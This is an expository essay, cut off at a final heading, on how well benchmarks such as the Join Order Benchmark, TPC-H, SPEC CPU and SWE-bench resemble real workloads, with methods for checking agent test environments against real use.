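*How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2015) tested optimizers on real data from IMDb, an online film database. The data filled 21 tables, the largest with 36 million rows. Many columns were correlated, including some in different tables. For instance, actors born in Paris are more likely to appear in French films.

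They wrote 113 queries with 3 to 16 joins each, which became the Join Order Benchmark (JOB). One query asks for the ratings and release dates of all films made by US companies. They loaded the data into PostgreSQL, the research database HyPer and three commercial systems, collected each system's estimates for every intermediate step, and counted the true number of rows. Their measure of error, the q-error, is the factor by which an estimate is wrong in either direction:

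q-error = max(estimate / true number, true number / estimate)

For the Honda Accords, it is 50/5 = 10.

Most estimates for a single table were good, with a median q-error between 1.00 and 1.06. Joins were much harder to estimate. PostgreSQL was wrong by a factor of ten or more in 16% of its estimates for one join, 32% for two joins and 52% for three. The best of the five systems did only somewhat better, at 15%, 25% and 36%. All five were regularly wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

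PostgreSQL's estimates were far more accurate on three of the larger TPC-H queries than on four JOB queries. The queries differ as well as the data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of TPC-H's data generator. But the generator follows the same assumptions as the estimator, which is a good reason to expect this result.

Leis and colleagues also measured how much the errors slowed PostgreSQL down. They modified it to accept the true row counts and compared the resulting plans with the ones it normally chose. About 36% of the queries took at least twice as long with PostgreSQL's own estimates, and 5% took more than 100 times as long. After they disabled the riskiest nested-loop joins and let hash tables grow while a query ran, fewer than 4% of the queries took more than twice as long. When they added more indexes, which give the optimizer more plans to choose from, the figure rose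 to 40%. How much a bad estimate slows a query therefore depends on how heavily the rest of the database relies on that estimate.

In their retrospective *Still Asking*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) don't claim that JOB's handwritten queries represent real use. Optimizers tend to underestimate row counts on JOB as the number of joins grows, but to overestimate them on SQLStorm, a newer benchmark with queries generated by language models. Using real data therefore doesn't remove the bias from choosing the queries.

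### What Amazon's customers run

van Renen, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Why TPC Is Not Enough*, compared both TPC benchmarks with the use of Amazon Redshift, a cloud service for analysing large amounts of data. They couldn't read customers' queries or tables, so they worked from anonymized statistics, mostly covering one month. They ran the benchmarks on three terabytes of generated data and included the rarely used steps that add and delete rows.

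| Feature | Redshift | TPC-H | TPC-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time spent on read-only queries | 28.6% | 91.6% | 86.7% |
| Queries that finish within 0.1 seconds | 62.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Running time spent on queries longer than 10 minutes | 41.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Columns of variable-length text | 52.1% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| Table scans with no filter | 20.9% | 51.1% | 35.7% |
| Highest unevenness score for a column | 4.2 × 10²³⁹ | 2 | 500 |

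The running times depend partly on how much data the researchers chose to generate. The last row tests the uniformity assumption by setting aside a column's most common values and comparing the spread of the rest with a perfectly even spread, which would score 1. No TPC-H column scored above 2. The study doesn't test independence in the same way, because its statistics describe one column at a time and can't show whether makes and models are correlated.

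Real queries also repeat. In half of Redshift's clusters, exact repeats made up 80% of the queries, while a single run of TPC-H has none. A database that stores answers and reuses them when a query repeats would save a lot of work for these customers but gain nothing on TPC-H. Van Renen and colleagues conclude that the fastest database on the benchmarks isn't necessarily the fastest for customers. Amazon has an interest in that conclusion because several Redshift features exploit repetition, but studies of its competitor Snowflake also found large differences between TPC-H and real use.

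### A benchmark built from the measurements

The Redshift team published records of the queries run on 400 customer systems, without the query text or the data. *Redbench* (Wehrstein, Stemmer and colleagues, 2025) turns such records into a benchmark that others can run. For each recorded query, a program reads the arrival time, the tables used, the number of joins and whether the query repeated an earlier one. The program then picks a similar query from an existing benchmark or writes a new one, and runs it on the IMDb data at the same point in the sequence.

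The order matters because changing a table can make a stored answer outdated. Wehrstein and colleagues therefore counted repeats in two ways and compared Redbench with a simple baseline that ran existing benchmark queries in rotation.

| Workload | Queries that repeat an earlier one | Repeats whose stored answer is still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Redshift records | 73% | 72% |
| Redbench, newly written queries | 79% | 73% |
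| Redbench, existing queries | 98% | 97% |
| Existing queries in rotation | 74% | 0% |

(Both columns are shares of all read-only queries.)

The rotation has almost exactly the right share of repeats, but a write always comes between a query and its repeat, so stored answers are useless. An evaluator who checked only the first column would have called the rotation realistic. The version of Redbench that reuses existing queries would instead make storing answers look too useful.

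Storing answers did not speed up traditional benchmarks on two commercial systems, but it made some Redbench workloads more than three times as fast. Much of Redbench is still guesswork, because the records don't include the customers' data or show exactly how their queries joined the tables.

### What synthetic tables are good for

An evaluator can generate synthetic tables as large as the test requires. The IMDb data, by contrast, takes up only 3.6 gigabytes, which is too little to test a system that spreads its work over many machines. Synthetic tables also contain no customer records and make tests repeatable, as other synthetic data does.

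TPC-H's synthetic tables also support some comparisons well. If two databases execute the same plan on the same tables, the difference in time shows which one reads, joins and adds up rows faster on data of that kind. A developer can run TPC-H before and after a change to see whether it slowed anything down. Van Renen and colleagues still want a benchmark like TPC-H for testing query execution. TPC-H results are much weaker evidence about which optimizer estimates better, or whether storing answers is worth the effort.

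Synthetic data can also contain correlated values. The Social Network Benchmark, which Leis and colleagues mention in their retrospective, deliberately generates them and has queries that depend on them. A generator could produce several versions of the car table, from one in which make and model are unrelated to one in which the model always determines the make. Running the same query on each version would show how fast the estimates get worse as the correlation gets stronger, which is hard to do with real data.

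TPC-H is a weak test of optimizers because its generated data fits the assumptions built into them. If a system works only when some assumption holds, and the generator always makes it hold, no amount of generated data will expose the failure. The designers needn't have copied the assumptions from the systems, since evenly spread values and unrelated columns are the simplest choice for both a generator and an estimator. KernelBench's random inputs similarly hid the mistake in the kernel that matched predictions with the wrong targets.

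### Environments written by language models

Language models now write many of the emails, records and customer messages in agent tests, and the agents reading them are built on language models too. A model might phrase a complaint in wording that is predictable to a similar model, or put the important fact where that model would look first. Nobody appears to have measured how much this inflates agents' scores in a complete generated environment compared with a real one, though there is evidence about parts of the question.

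The closest experiment is in *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), which tests whether agents find and solve problems without being asked. Three models generated 53 test cases each, with 75 distractors per case, and GPT-5 attempted all of them. Its F1 score for retrieving the right information (which combines completeness and precision, with a maximum of 1) was 0.951 on data from GPT-5-mini, 0.882 on data from GPT-4.1 and 0.564 on data from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 may have an advantage on text from its own family, or Claude's cases may have been harder for every model. It is unclear which, because no other model attempted the cases.

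Separating the two explanations takes at least two agents and two generators. If agent A belongs to the same family as generator A, and agent B to the same family as generator B, then

family advantage = (A on A's data − A on B's data) − (B on A's data − B on B's data)

Suppose agent A scores 90% on A's data and 60% on B's, while agent B scores 85% and 55%. Both lose 30 points on B's data, so the family advantage is zero and B's data is just harder. If agent B instead scored 60% on A's data and 85% on B's, the family advantage would be 30 − (−25) = 55 points.

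*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) comes closer to this design. It compares each model's score on tasks written by its own model family with its score on the rest. The average difference was only 0.5 points, but individual models ranged from 19.0 points worse on their own family's tasks to 28.2 points better. GLM-5.1 passed 71.9% of its own family's tasks in all three attempts and 46.4% of the others, which raised its place on the leaderboard. Some of these gaps may reflect differences in how hard each family's tasks are.

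The effect is clearer in machine translation. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts for translation from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. On average, each model ranked better on its own texts than on the others', even when an independent program scored the translations. The bias grew when the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations. Each model's texts were more like one another than like the other models' texts, even though the models were told to vary them. More varied texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The effect may be smaller for English emails, since the models write more varied text in languages they know well.

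*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers directly with people. In the study, 451 people played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, and 31 simulators did the same tasks. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. The simulators were more cooperative and gave more information at the start than people did. For example, GPT-4o, playing a customer, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people.

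This shows that a generated part of an environment can be easier than the real one, but it doesn't show that a shared model family is the reason. The people were paid to play a role, so real customers might behave differently from them too. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

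### Checking generated data against real data

Language models seem less likely than simple generators to produce mismatched values such as a Toyota Accord. *LAKEGEN* (2025) notes that typical filler-data tools don't match postcodes to cities, while an older OpenAI model got nearly all of them right. Programs designed to imitate whole tables vary more. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) used a table in which each level of education corresponds to a fixed number of years. One method broke this rule in 61% of its rows, two others in fewer than 0.2%, and the paper's own method in none. A table can obey strict rules like these and still miss a looser pattern, such as the link between Paris-born actors and French films.

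Researchers have also begun to check simulated tools. *MCP-Persona* (2026) took 50 recorded interactions with the workplace app Lark, half of them failures, recreated the state before each one, and compared the simulated tools' replies with the real ones. This tests whether the tools behave correctly, including when an interaction fails, but not whether the app's records are realistic.

Li and colleagues' survey of agent environments describes other measures, including expert review and a test of whether a language model can tell real websites from generated ones. A model that shares the generator's assumptions may not detect what is missing from the generated sites. *EnvSimBench* (2026) avoids a similar circularity by checking simulated environments against answers computed by a program.

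The online shop could start with its own records. For any two properties, it can compare how often they occur together with how often independence predicts:

lift = share with both / (share with the first × share with the second)

For Hondas and Accords, the lift is 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 10. In the table with separately drawn makes and models, it is about 1. The shop might calculate the lift for kettles and complaints about leaks in both its real mail and the invented mailbox. A result near 1 in the invented mailbox would suggest that the generator ignored the connection. A language model could also exaggerate the connection and make almost every kettle complaint about a leak, because leaks are the typical complaint. The agent could then guess the problem without reading the message.

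## SPEC CPU: measuring whether a benchmark resembles real programs

Researchers compared TPC-H with customers' real queries one feature at a time, but processor researchers have a method that combines many features into a single distance between two programs. They often apply it to SPEC CPU, the standard set of programs for comparing processors. They have also studied whether a program's small practice inputs exercise it the way its full inputs do, which is similar to asking whether a mailbox of five emails can stand in for a real one.

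### Real programs, altered for testing

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) released the first version of SPEC CPU in 1989 and the latest, CPU2026, in May 2026. Its committee includes people from Intel, AMD, IBM and other companies that make processors or computers. CPU2026 has four groups of benchmarks, 52 in total, based on real software such as a C compiler, the Python interpreter and a chess engine. A tester times each program and takes the ratio between that time and a reference machine's time. A group's score is the geometric mean of these ratios.

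*SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the committee made sure that every machine would do the same work and get the same answer. The committee replaced true random numbers with repeatable ones and removed code written for particular processors. These changes can make a program behave very differently from the original, and the committee dropped several candidates for this reason. One was llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary processors. Without its processor-specific code, it spent 95% of its time in one inefficient loop.

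Another candidate, HiGHS, solves optimisation problems. Different machines can reach a solution by different routes and therefore do different amounts of work. The committee could have guaranteed equal work only by using a trivial problem with one route, so it left HiGHS out. It kept another solver, MiniZinc, by giving it problems that have no solution. MiniZinc then has to rule out every possibility, a far from trivial task that takes the same work on every machine.

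### Compilers tuned to a benchmark

A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, so a better compiler can raise a score on the same hardware. The 1989 release included matrix300, which only multiplied matrices. It spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code, according to the textbook supplement *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*. An improved compiler split the matrices into blocks, which greatly reduced accesses to main memory. This made matrix300 more than nine times as fast but had essentially no effect on eight of the release's ten programs.

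With ten programs, a ninefold gain on one multiplies the geometric mean by 9^(1/10), an increase of about 25%. SPEC published the results in late 1991 and dropped matrix300 from its 1992 release. The largest group in CPU2026 has 14 programs, so the same gain there would raise the score by 17%.

A second program, eqntott, stayed in the suite until 1995. It spent about 80% of its time in a short routine that compares lists of 16-bit numbers, and some compilers began to load several of these numbers at once. *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* (Weicker, 1995) proposes two checks for telling a general improvement from one aimed at the benchmark. The compiler should still produce correct code for other programs, and similar programs should also get faster. For the second check, a tester writes a program nearly identical to the benchmark and examines how the compiler handles it. Someone evaluating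 an agent can do the same by changing the names and amounts in a task.

A later case involved a benchmark's data as well as its code. In a note on a Dell server's results page, SPEC (2022) ruled that the Intel compiler used in the test had used advance knowledge of the code and dataset of one CPU2017 program, xalancbmk, to apply a transformation with few other uses. SPEC no longer publishes results that rely on it, but keeps the old ones as a historical record. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* counts more than 2,600 results with this note. The ruling doesn't give the size of the speed gain.

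The CPU2017 rules from SPEC (2020) already required an optimization to help a wider class of programs than the benchmarks themselves. SPEC's rules for CPU2026 also have a separate section that disallows "benchmark specials". Madhav and colleagues describe another defence, which is to run many of the programs on several inputs. A trick that works on one input may fail on the others.

### Measuring the distance between programs

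Workload characterization means describing workloads by measured features to compare them. The usual method has six steps, shown here with three programs and invented numbers.

**1. Choosing the features.** The two features here are cache misses and branches. A cache miss occurs when the processor doesn't find data in its fast memory and has to fetch it from slower memory. A branch is a point where a program chooses which instruction to run next.

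**2. Measure them.** Processors have built-in counters for such events, so the researcher runs each program and reads the counters.

| Program | Cache misses per million instructions | Branches per 100 instructions | Cache misses, rescaled | Branches, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video converter | 1,000 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Interpreter | 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Compiler | 3,000 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

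**3. Put the features on one scale.** In the original units, the interpreter is about 1,000 away from both other programs, because the branch numbers are too small to matter. To fix this, the researcher rescales each value:

rescaled value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviations here are 1,000 and 5. On the new scale, the interpreter and the compiler are √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 apart, and the video converter is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 from each.

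**4. Remove overlap.** Features often measure partly the same thing. Suppose the researcher had recorded cache misses twice under different names. The video converter would then be 3.00 from the compiler but only 2.45 from the interpreter, though nothing about the programs had changed. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations called components, ordered by how much of the variation each one holds. In the example with two features, the components are

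component 1 = (cache misses + branches) / √2

component 2 = (cache misses − branches) / √2

The first component holds 75% of the variation and the second holds 25%. PCA only rotates the data, so a feature recorded twice still counts twice unless the researcher also rescales the components or deletes the duplicate.

Researchers usually keep only the leading components, which can hide real differences. The interpreter and the compiler both score 0.71 on component 1, so they look identical if the researcher drops component 2, even though they differ on both original features.

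**5. Clustering the programs.** Hierarchical clustering starts with each program in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. With both components kept, the interpreter and the compiler merge at a distance of 1.41, and the video converter joins them at 2.24.

**6. Reading the distances.** A distance of 2.24 means little until the researcher compares it with the usual spacing between programs in the set.

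*Characterizing and Subsetting Big Data Workloads* (Jia, Zhan and colleagues, 2014) shows why it is worth measuring similarity instead of guessing it. Jia and colleagues ran 16 data-processing jobs, such as sorting and counting words, on each of two software systems, and measured 45 features of the resulting 32 workloads. In the first round of clustering, 80% of the clusters contained only jobs that ran on the same system. The system therefore affected similarity more than the job's purpose did, and grouping the jobs by purpose would have put dissimilar ones together. Jia and colleagues used the clusters to reduce the 32 workloads to seven.

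### How close CPU2026 is to other workloads

Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the new suite in *SPEC CPU2026*. They measured 19 features, including cache misses, wrongly predicted branches, memory traffic and the mix of instructions, on nine machines with Intel, AMD, Ampere and Nvidia processors. This gave each program 19 × 9 = 171 values, and the first eight components accounted for 80.9% of the variation.

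The researchers compared the suite with two specialised benchmarks, DCPerf, which imitates the services of large datacenters, and MLPerf, which runs machine-learning models. Several SPEC programs merged with DCPerf workloads at distances of 1 to 2, while MLPerf workloads stayed at distances of 3 to 8. The original features help explain the gap between SPEC and MLPerf. Vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, make up 26.5% of instructions in MLPerf, compared with 1.8% in the SPEC group that uses them most.

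DCPerf still demands much more of the part of the processor that fetches instructions, with 17.4 instruction-cache misses per 1,000 instructions, compared with 2.3 in one of SPEC's integer groups. A moderate overall distance can hide a large difference in one feature, so researchers should check individual features as well as the overall distance.

Li and colleagues also measured a coding agent on two sets of programming problems and a web-search agent on two sets of questions. The distance from these four workloads to the nearest SPEC program ranged from 0.9 to 1.6, while the median distance from a SPEC program to its nearest neighbour in the suite was 1.0. By these features, the workloads were roughly as close to a SPEC program as SPEC programs are to one another. They clustered with the Python interpreter and three simulators.

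Li and colleagues conclude that CPU2026 already covers this kind of work. But their four workloads come from only two agent designs, and they measured the software around the language model but not the model's own computation. They had also worked with SPEC on the clustering analysis used to select the programs, so their assessment isn't independent.

Machine-learning models do a lot of matrix multiplication, so Li and colleagues tested whether adding a program like matrix300 would bring the suite closer to MLPerf. The matrix program was at a distance of 2.38 from an MLPerf image-recognition workload and 3.72 from the nearest SPEC program. Adding it reduced the suite's distance to MLPerf's matrix-heavy workloads from 3.58 to 3.09. It brought the suite no closer to the recommendation and graph workloads, so it closed only 9% of the overall gap. One extreme item represents only the few workloads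 that resemble it, and adding one very crowded mailbox to a set of sparse ones would have the same limitation.

**Choosing a subset.** Running the whole suite takes a long time, especially on a simulated processor. Li and colleagues therefore clustered each of the four groups and picked the most central program from each cluster, which left four or five per group. They report that these subsets preserve 96.4% to 99.9% of the suite's behaviour, but their formula only compares average scores:

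accuracy = 1 − |subset's mean score − full group's mean score| / full group's mean score

Two programs that score 2 and 8 have a geometric mean of 4. The formula therefore rates them as 100% accurate in representing a group in which every program scores 4. The clustering makes such a mismatch less likely, but the percentage doesn't rule it out. Likewise, an evaluator could cut an agent benchmark from 200 tasks to 40 without changing the average pass rate and still lose every task in which the agent should refuse.

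### Small inputs and full inputs

SPEC supplies each program with three sizes of input. The test input is for quickly checking that the program works. The train input lets a compiler observe a short run before it optimizes the program. Only the full reference input counts towards a published score. Researchers sometimes use the smaller inputs to save time, as an evaluator might use a small fixture.

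*SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the test, train and full inputs on an Intel machine. In the groups that measure throughput, programs execute on average 15% to 20% as many instructions with the train inputs as with the full inputs, and about 2% as many with the test inputs. Average speed, in instructions per clock cycle, differed by less than 15% between the three sizes in every group. For 36 of the 52 programs, speed with the train input was within 20% of speed with the full input.

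A program could run at about the same speed on its train input as on its full input and still behave very differently. With its train input, the Python interpreter came within 5% of its full-input speed but had only 15% as many instruction-cache misses per instruction. The database SQLite also ran at about the same speed but had 29% as many last-level cache misses. A network simulator mispredicted four times as many branches. Lin and colleagues accept train inputs for rough speed estimates but not for studies of memory or branch prediction, and consider the test inputs too small to be representative at all.

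#### Which code the small input exercises

In *Control-Flow Profiling for Workload Representativeness* (2026), Mahesh Madhav, the first author of the committee's paper, examines the paths programs take through their code. Madhav runs the same compiled program on a small and a full input. For each run, tools count the branches taken, the calls from one part of the program to another, and how often the program executes each basic block, a stretch of instructions with no branch in the middle.

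Suppose a full input runs block A 10 times, block B 20 times and block C 70 times. A small input that runs only A and B reaches two of the three blocks. But those two account for just 30 of the 100 block executions in the full run, so

coverage = (full-run executions of blocks the small run also reaches) / (all full-run executions) = 30%

A second small input might run A 90 times and B and C five times each. Its coverage is 100%, but it mostly runs code that the full input rarely uses. Madhav therefore also calculates the overlap by adding up the smaller of each block's two shares. Here the overlap is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05, or 20%.

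The study covers 49 pairs of train and full inputs from CPU2017 and CPU2026. The table shows five of them.

| Program | Block executions covered | Calls covered |
|---|---|---|
| cactus, astrophysics | 100% | 100% |
| lbm, fluid flow (2026 version) | 100% | 100% |
| lbm, fluid flow (2017 version) | 99.0% | 51.5% |
| gem5, processor simulation | 54.7% | 51.0% |
| abc, circuit design | 48.8% | 67.3% |

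The train input for abc uses only some of the program's commands, so it misses more than half of what the full input does. The small input for the 2017 version of lbm covers almost all of the blocks but misses nearly half of the calls. However, the small inputs for cactus and the newer lbm cover everything the full runs do.

Madhav also compared two full inputs for abc, one used to measure throughput and the other to time a single run. The first covered 99.99% of the block executions in the second, but the overlap was only 13.8%. High coverage therefore doesn't mean that the two runs concentrate their execution in the same blocks. Madhav doesn't set a passing score for any of these measures, because the right score depends on what the small input is for.

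An evaluator could profile an agent's steps in a similar way. Suppose the online shop's agent takes 1,000 steps in a private copy of the real mailbox: 300 opening messages, 300 looking up orders, 250 paging through search results and 150 comparing customers with similar names. In a fixture of five emails, it only opens messages and looks up orders. Those two kinds of step make up 600 of the 1,000, so the fixture covers 60% of them, and the agent could pass every task in it without ever going past the first page of search results.

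SPEC's programs do the same work on every run, but an agent may not, so the evaluator should run the agent several times in each mailbox to measure how much its steps vary by chance. Madhav made the same check by profiling three programs three times on each input. The smallest difference between a train input and a full input was more than 2,400 times the largest difference between repeated runs. An agent's runs will vary far more, so the evaluator will need more of them.

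### What processor features can't show

The distance between two workloads depends on which features the researcher measures, and it can't reflect differences that none of those features capture. In the toy example, the video converter is equally far from the other two programs. If the researcher had measured only cache misses, the converter would be twice as far from the compiler as from the interpreter.

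Even detailed features can miss what makes a piece of work hard. Simulating a whole SPEC run can take weeks or months, so researchers often use SimPoint, which splits a run into short intervals, clusters them by the code they execute and picks one from each cluster to simulate. Lin and colleagues checked SimPoint against the measured speed of every interval. It was accurate for programs that ran steadily, but its estimates for others were off by up to 43%, because intervals that execute the same code can run at very different speeds. When Lin and colleagues kept the clusters but chose each representative by its measured speed, every error fell to 2.6% or less.

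Agent tasks have a similar problem. Two tasks might both require an agent to search for a customer, open an order and send a reply. In one, the search returns one customer named Dana, while in the other it returns two, and the agent has to work out which of them wrote. Because the sequence of tool calls is the same, the tasks would look like near-duplicates if compared on that basis.

Processor counters are even less informative about an agent's ability, because sending a reply to the wrong Dana takes nearly the same instructions as sending it to the right one. A chip designer can use the counters to see that an agent's software puts about the same load on a processor as a Python interpreter does. But the distances of 0.9 to 1.6 in Li and colleagues' study are not evidence that SPEC's programs, or the agents' tasks, require any particular skill.

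Their study also compares benchmarks with other benchmarks. If CPU2026 is close to DCPerf, it resembles real datacenters only to the extent that DCPerf does. The Redshift study of TPC-H had stronger evidence about real use because it used records of customers' own queries.

### Using the method for agent tests

The method can still work for agents if the evaluator measures different features. These should describe what makes the task difficult, such as how many records could be mistaken for the right one, how many the agent must process, and whether the right outcome is to change nothing. For the shop, these features are better than email length, although email length is easier to count.

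The evaluator also needs to measure real requests the same way as test tasks. Companies may not want to release their customers' messages, but they may be able to share summary counts. Madhav built this option into the profiling tools so that companies can compare private workloads without sharing detailed records.

Some features depend on the agent as well as the task, just as SPEC measurements depend on the compiler. When Lin and colleagues changed only the compiler version, the number of instructions or the speed per cycle changed by more than 10% for nine of the 52 programs. The chess engine executed only 21% as many instructions with the newer compiler. For agents, the number of tool calls will change from model to model, so an evaluator should compare test and real tasks with the same agent and tools. Counts from the data, such as the number of customers named Dana, are safer to compare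 because they don't change with the agent.

The shop should then measure distances in both directions, from each test task to the nearest real request and from each real request to the nearest test task. Suppose it measures 200 past requests, and each is typically 0.5 from its nearest neighbour. A test task that is 3 away from every real request is probably unrealistic. If 60 of the 200 requests have no test task within 1.5, the test leaves out 30% of the work, even if every task in it is realistic.

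Finally, the evaluator should check whether the distances predict anything about agents' results. The evaluator can run several agents on the same tasks and test whether pass rates are more similar within pairs of nearby tasks than within pairs of distant ones. If they aren't, the features have missed something that affects difficulty. The evaluator should exclude null agents from this check, because they can get identical results on two tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

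## SWE-bench: coding tasks compared with records of real use

Coding agents log their users' requests, so researchers can compare test tasks with real requests directly instead of relying on processor counters. In 2026, several groups made this comparison for SWE-bench, the best-known family of tests for coding agents. They found that real requests contain much less information than SWE-bench tasks and cover many kinds of work that SWE-bench doesn't test.

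### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench draws its tasks from problems that programmers had already solved in open-source projects. Each task starts from a repository (a project's files and their history) as it stood before the fix. The agent receives the code and an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. It explores the files and edits them to produce a patch. The grader runs tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. If they pass with the agent's patch, the task counts as solved. The original programmer's patch serves as the reference.

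SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, the top score had reached 97% by September 2026. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February because of contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a corrected release in which the developers repaired or retired 480 of those tasks (66%). Leading models already score close to the maximum on that version too.

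When most good agents pass nearly every task, their scores do little to help a company choose among them. The company also needs to know whether the tasks resemble its own work.

### Real requests leave out most of the detail

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, August 2026) compared 718 real requests with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and Pro. The requests came from SWE-chat, a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) built from the logs of developers who agreed to share them.

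Kim and colleagues used a language model to sort the content of each request into categories. For bug reports, the categories were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment, and additional information such as links. For feature requests, they were the feature, the motivation for it, and additional information. Of the real requests, 88% stated only the problem or feature, sometimes with additional information, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems.

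To measure the effect on agents, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in three steps:

1. **Sort the sentences.** A language model assigned each sentence of the original description to a category without changing its wording.
2. **Change the style.** The model rewrote the text in the casual, direct style of most real requests, but kept code, error messages and file names as they were.
3. **Leave information out.** The researchers assembled versions of each task with different categories missing. About three quarters of the tasks in the main test stated only the problem or feature, and the rest also had additional information.

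The instruction in one finished task is simply to add a "skip-checks" option to a Django command. The code, reference patch and tests are the same as in the original task.

All seven models scored lower on the short requests, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The drop ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth to second. Scores fell more on bug fixes than on features, by an average of 9.1 points compared with 3.7.

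Kim and colleagues then removed one category at a time and tested four of the models.

| Information | Real requests that include it | Benchmark problems that include it | Average change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bugs) | 5.4% | 73.5% | −8.0 points |
| Steps to reproduce (bugs) | 8.9% | 66.9% | Less than 1 point |
| Environment (bugs) | 3.3% | 25.9% | Less than 1 point |
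| Motivation (features) | 8.9% | 96.1% | −3.4 points |

Removing the desired behaviour caused a statistically significant loss for all four models, while removing the motivation did so for only one. Changing the style without removing information had no consistent effect. This suggests that a developer with time to write one more sentence would do best to describe what the program should do.

Part of the drop may come from unfair grading, because the tests still check behaviour that the shortened request may no longer mention. Suppose an issue says that a program crashes on an empty file and should show a warning. If the request leaves out the warning, an agent might reasonably make the program return an empty result and fail the tests. The shortened task then lacks task validity, because a capable agent can fail it by guessing wrong. A real user could reply that they wanted a warning. The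 seven models also didn't include the strongest available, which might guess better.

### Comparing whole sessions

*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (October 2026), by Slinko, Golubev and Titov of JetBrains, a company that makes programming software, analysed 4,782 sessions from the company's users. The sessions contained about 14,000 user messages, including those sent after the first, and a language model assigned each message to one of 16 types. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%, compared with 39.1% and 54.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. These two types therefore cover nearly the whole benchmark but less than half of what users asked for. Users also wanted the agent to explain code, plan changes, review work and run commands.

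These shares depend on who does the labelling. Kim and colleagues classified 56.5% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks as bug fixes, while JetBrains classified 39.1% that way. JetBrains also had three language models label the same 100 sessions, and any two models agreed on 76.1% of the labels on average. Both teams still found that bug fixes and features make up more than 90% of SWE-bench Pro.

Slinko and colleagues call the pattern of work in a set of sessions its task flow. It consists of three distributions: the number of messages per session, the types of message, and the transitions from one type to the next. To compare a benchmark's task flow with that of real users, they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If pᵢ is the share of type i among real messages and qᵢ its share in the benchmark, then

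JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity S. The alignment score combines the similarities for length, type and transitions:

score = 100 × (S_length × S_type × S_transition)^(1/3)

For example, similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 multiply to 0.336, whose cube root is about 0.695, so the score is about 69.5. A bad match on one measure lowers the score more than it would lower an ordinary average. Similarities of 1, 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7, but the score is only about 46.

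Similarity can be high even when the benchmark is missing something important. Suppose users ask for bug fixes in half of their messages and ask questions in the other half, while the benchmark has only bug fixes. The divergence is 0.31, so the similarity is 0.69, even though the benchmark leaves out half of what users ask for.

The score also depends on which sessions count as real use. Slinko and colleagues compared SWE-bench Pro only with sessions of at least three messages. Each original task has a single message, so its length similarity and score are both 0. But 50.9% of JetBrains' sessions had a single message too, so the zero mostly results from the decision to study long interactions.

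The same researchers took 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections and found a different task flow in each. Among longer sessions, SpecStory's were the most like JetBrains' but involved more planning. DataClaw's consisted mainly of short instructions to run things, while planning and running commands dominated SWE-chat. The researchers conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone, so developers should name the users their benchmark is meant to represent.

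SWE-bench's format is quite realistic for some users. *AgentLogs* (2026) describes a collection of sessions from GitHub, where developers can assign an issue to an agent that works alone until it submits a patch, much as in a SWE-bench task.

### Withholding information and spreading it out

Slinko and colleagues also tested whether agents do worse when they receive a task in steps. They used a language model to split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages, then gave four models the original and split versions. Splitting roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently raise or lower the success rate. They ran each condition three times and did no significance tests, so they could have missed a small effect.

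This is consistent with RealSWE, where less detailed requests lowered every model's score, because the two experiments changed different things. RealSWE removed information permanently. The JetBrains team required the split version to preserve every requirement, so the agent had been told everything by the third message. In the example of the empty file, a RealSWE agent might never learn that the user wants a warning. An agent in the JetBrains experiment might learn it in the second message, after it has already written something else, and have to redo the work. It can still pass, but the run costs more.

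Real sessions probably fall between the two. Kim and colleagues used only the first request of each session, so their 88% doesn't show how much users explain later. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns, often to correct it, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of them.

JetBrains' split tasks reached an alignment score of 59.6, and adding questions about the code raised it to 77.8. The score measures the number, type and order of messages, but not their difficulty. A developer could raise it by adding questions that any agent can answer, which would make the benchmark look more like real use but easier to pass.

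### How much work one session contains

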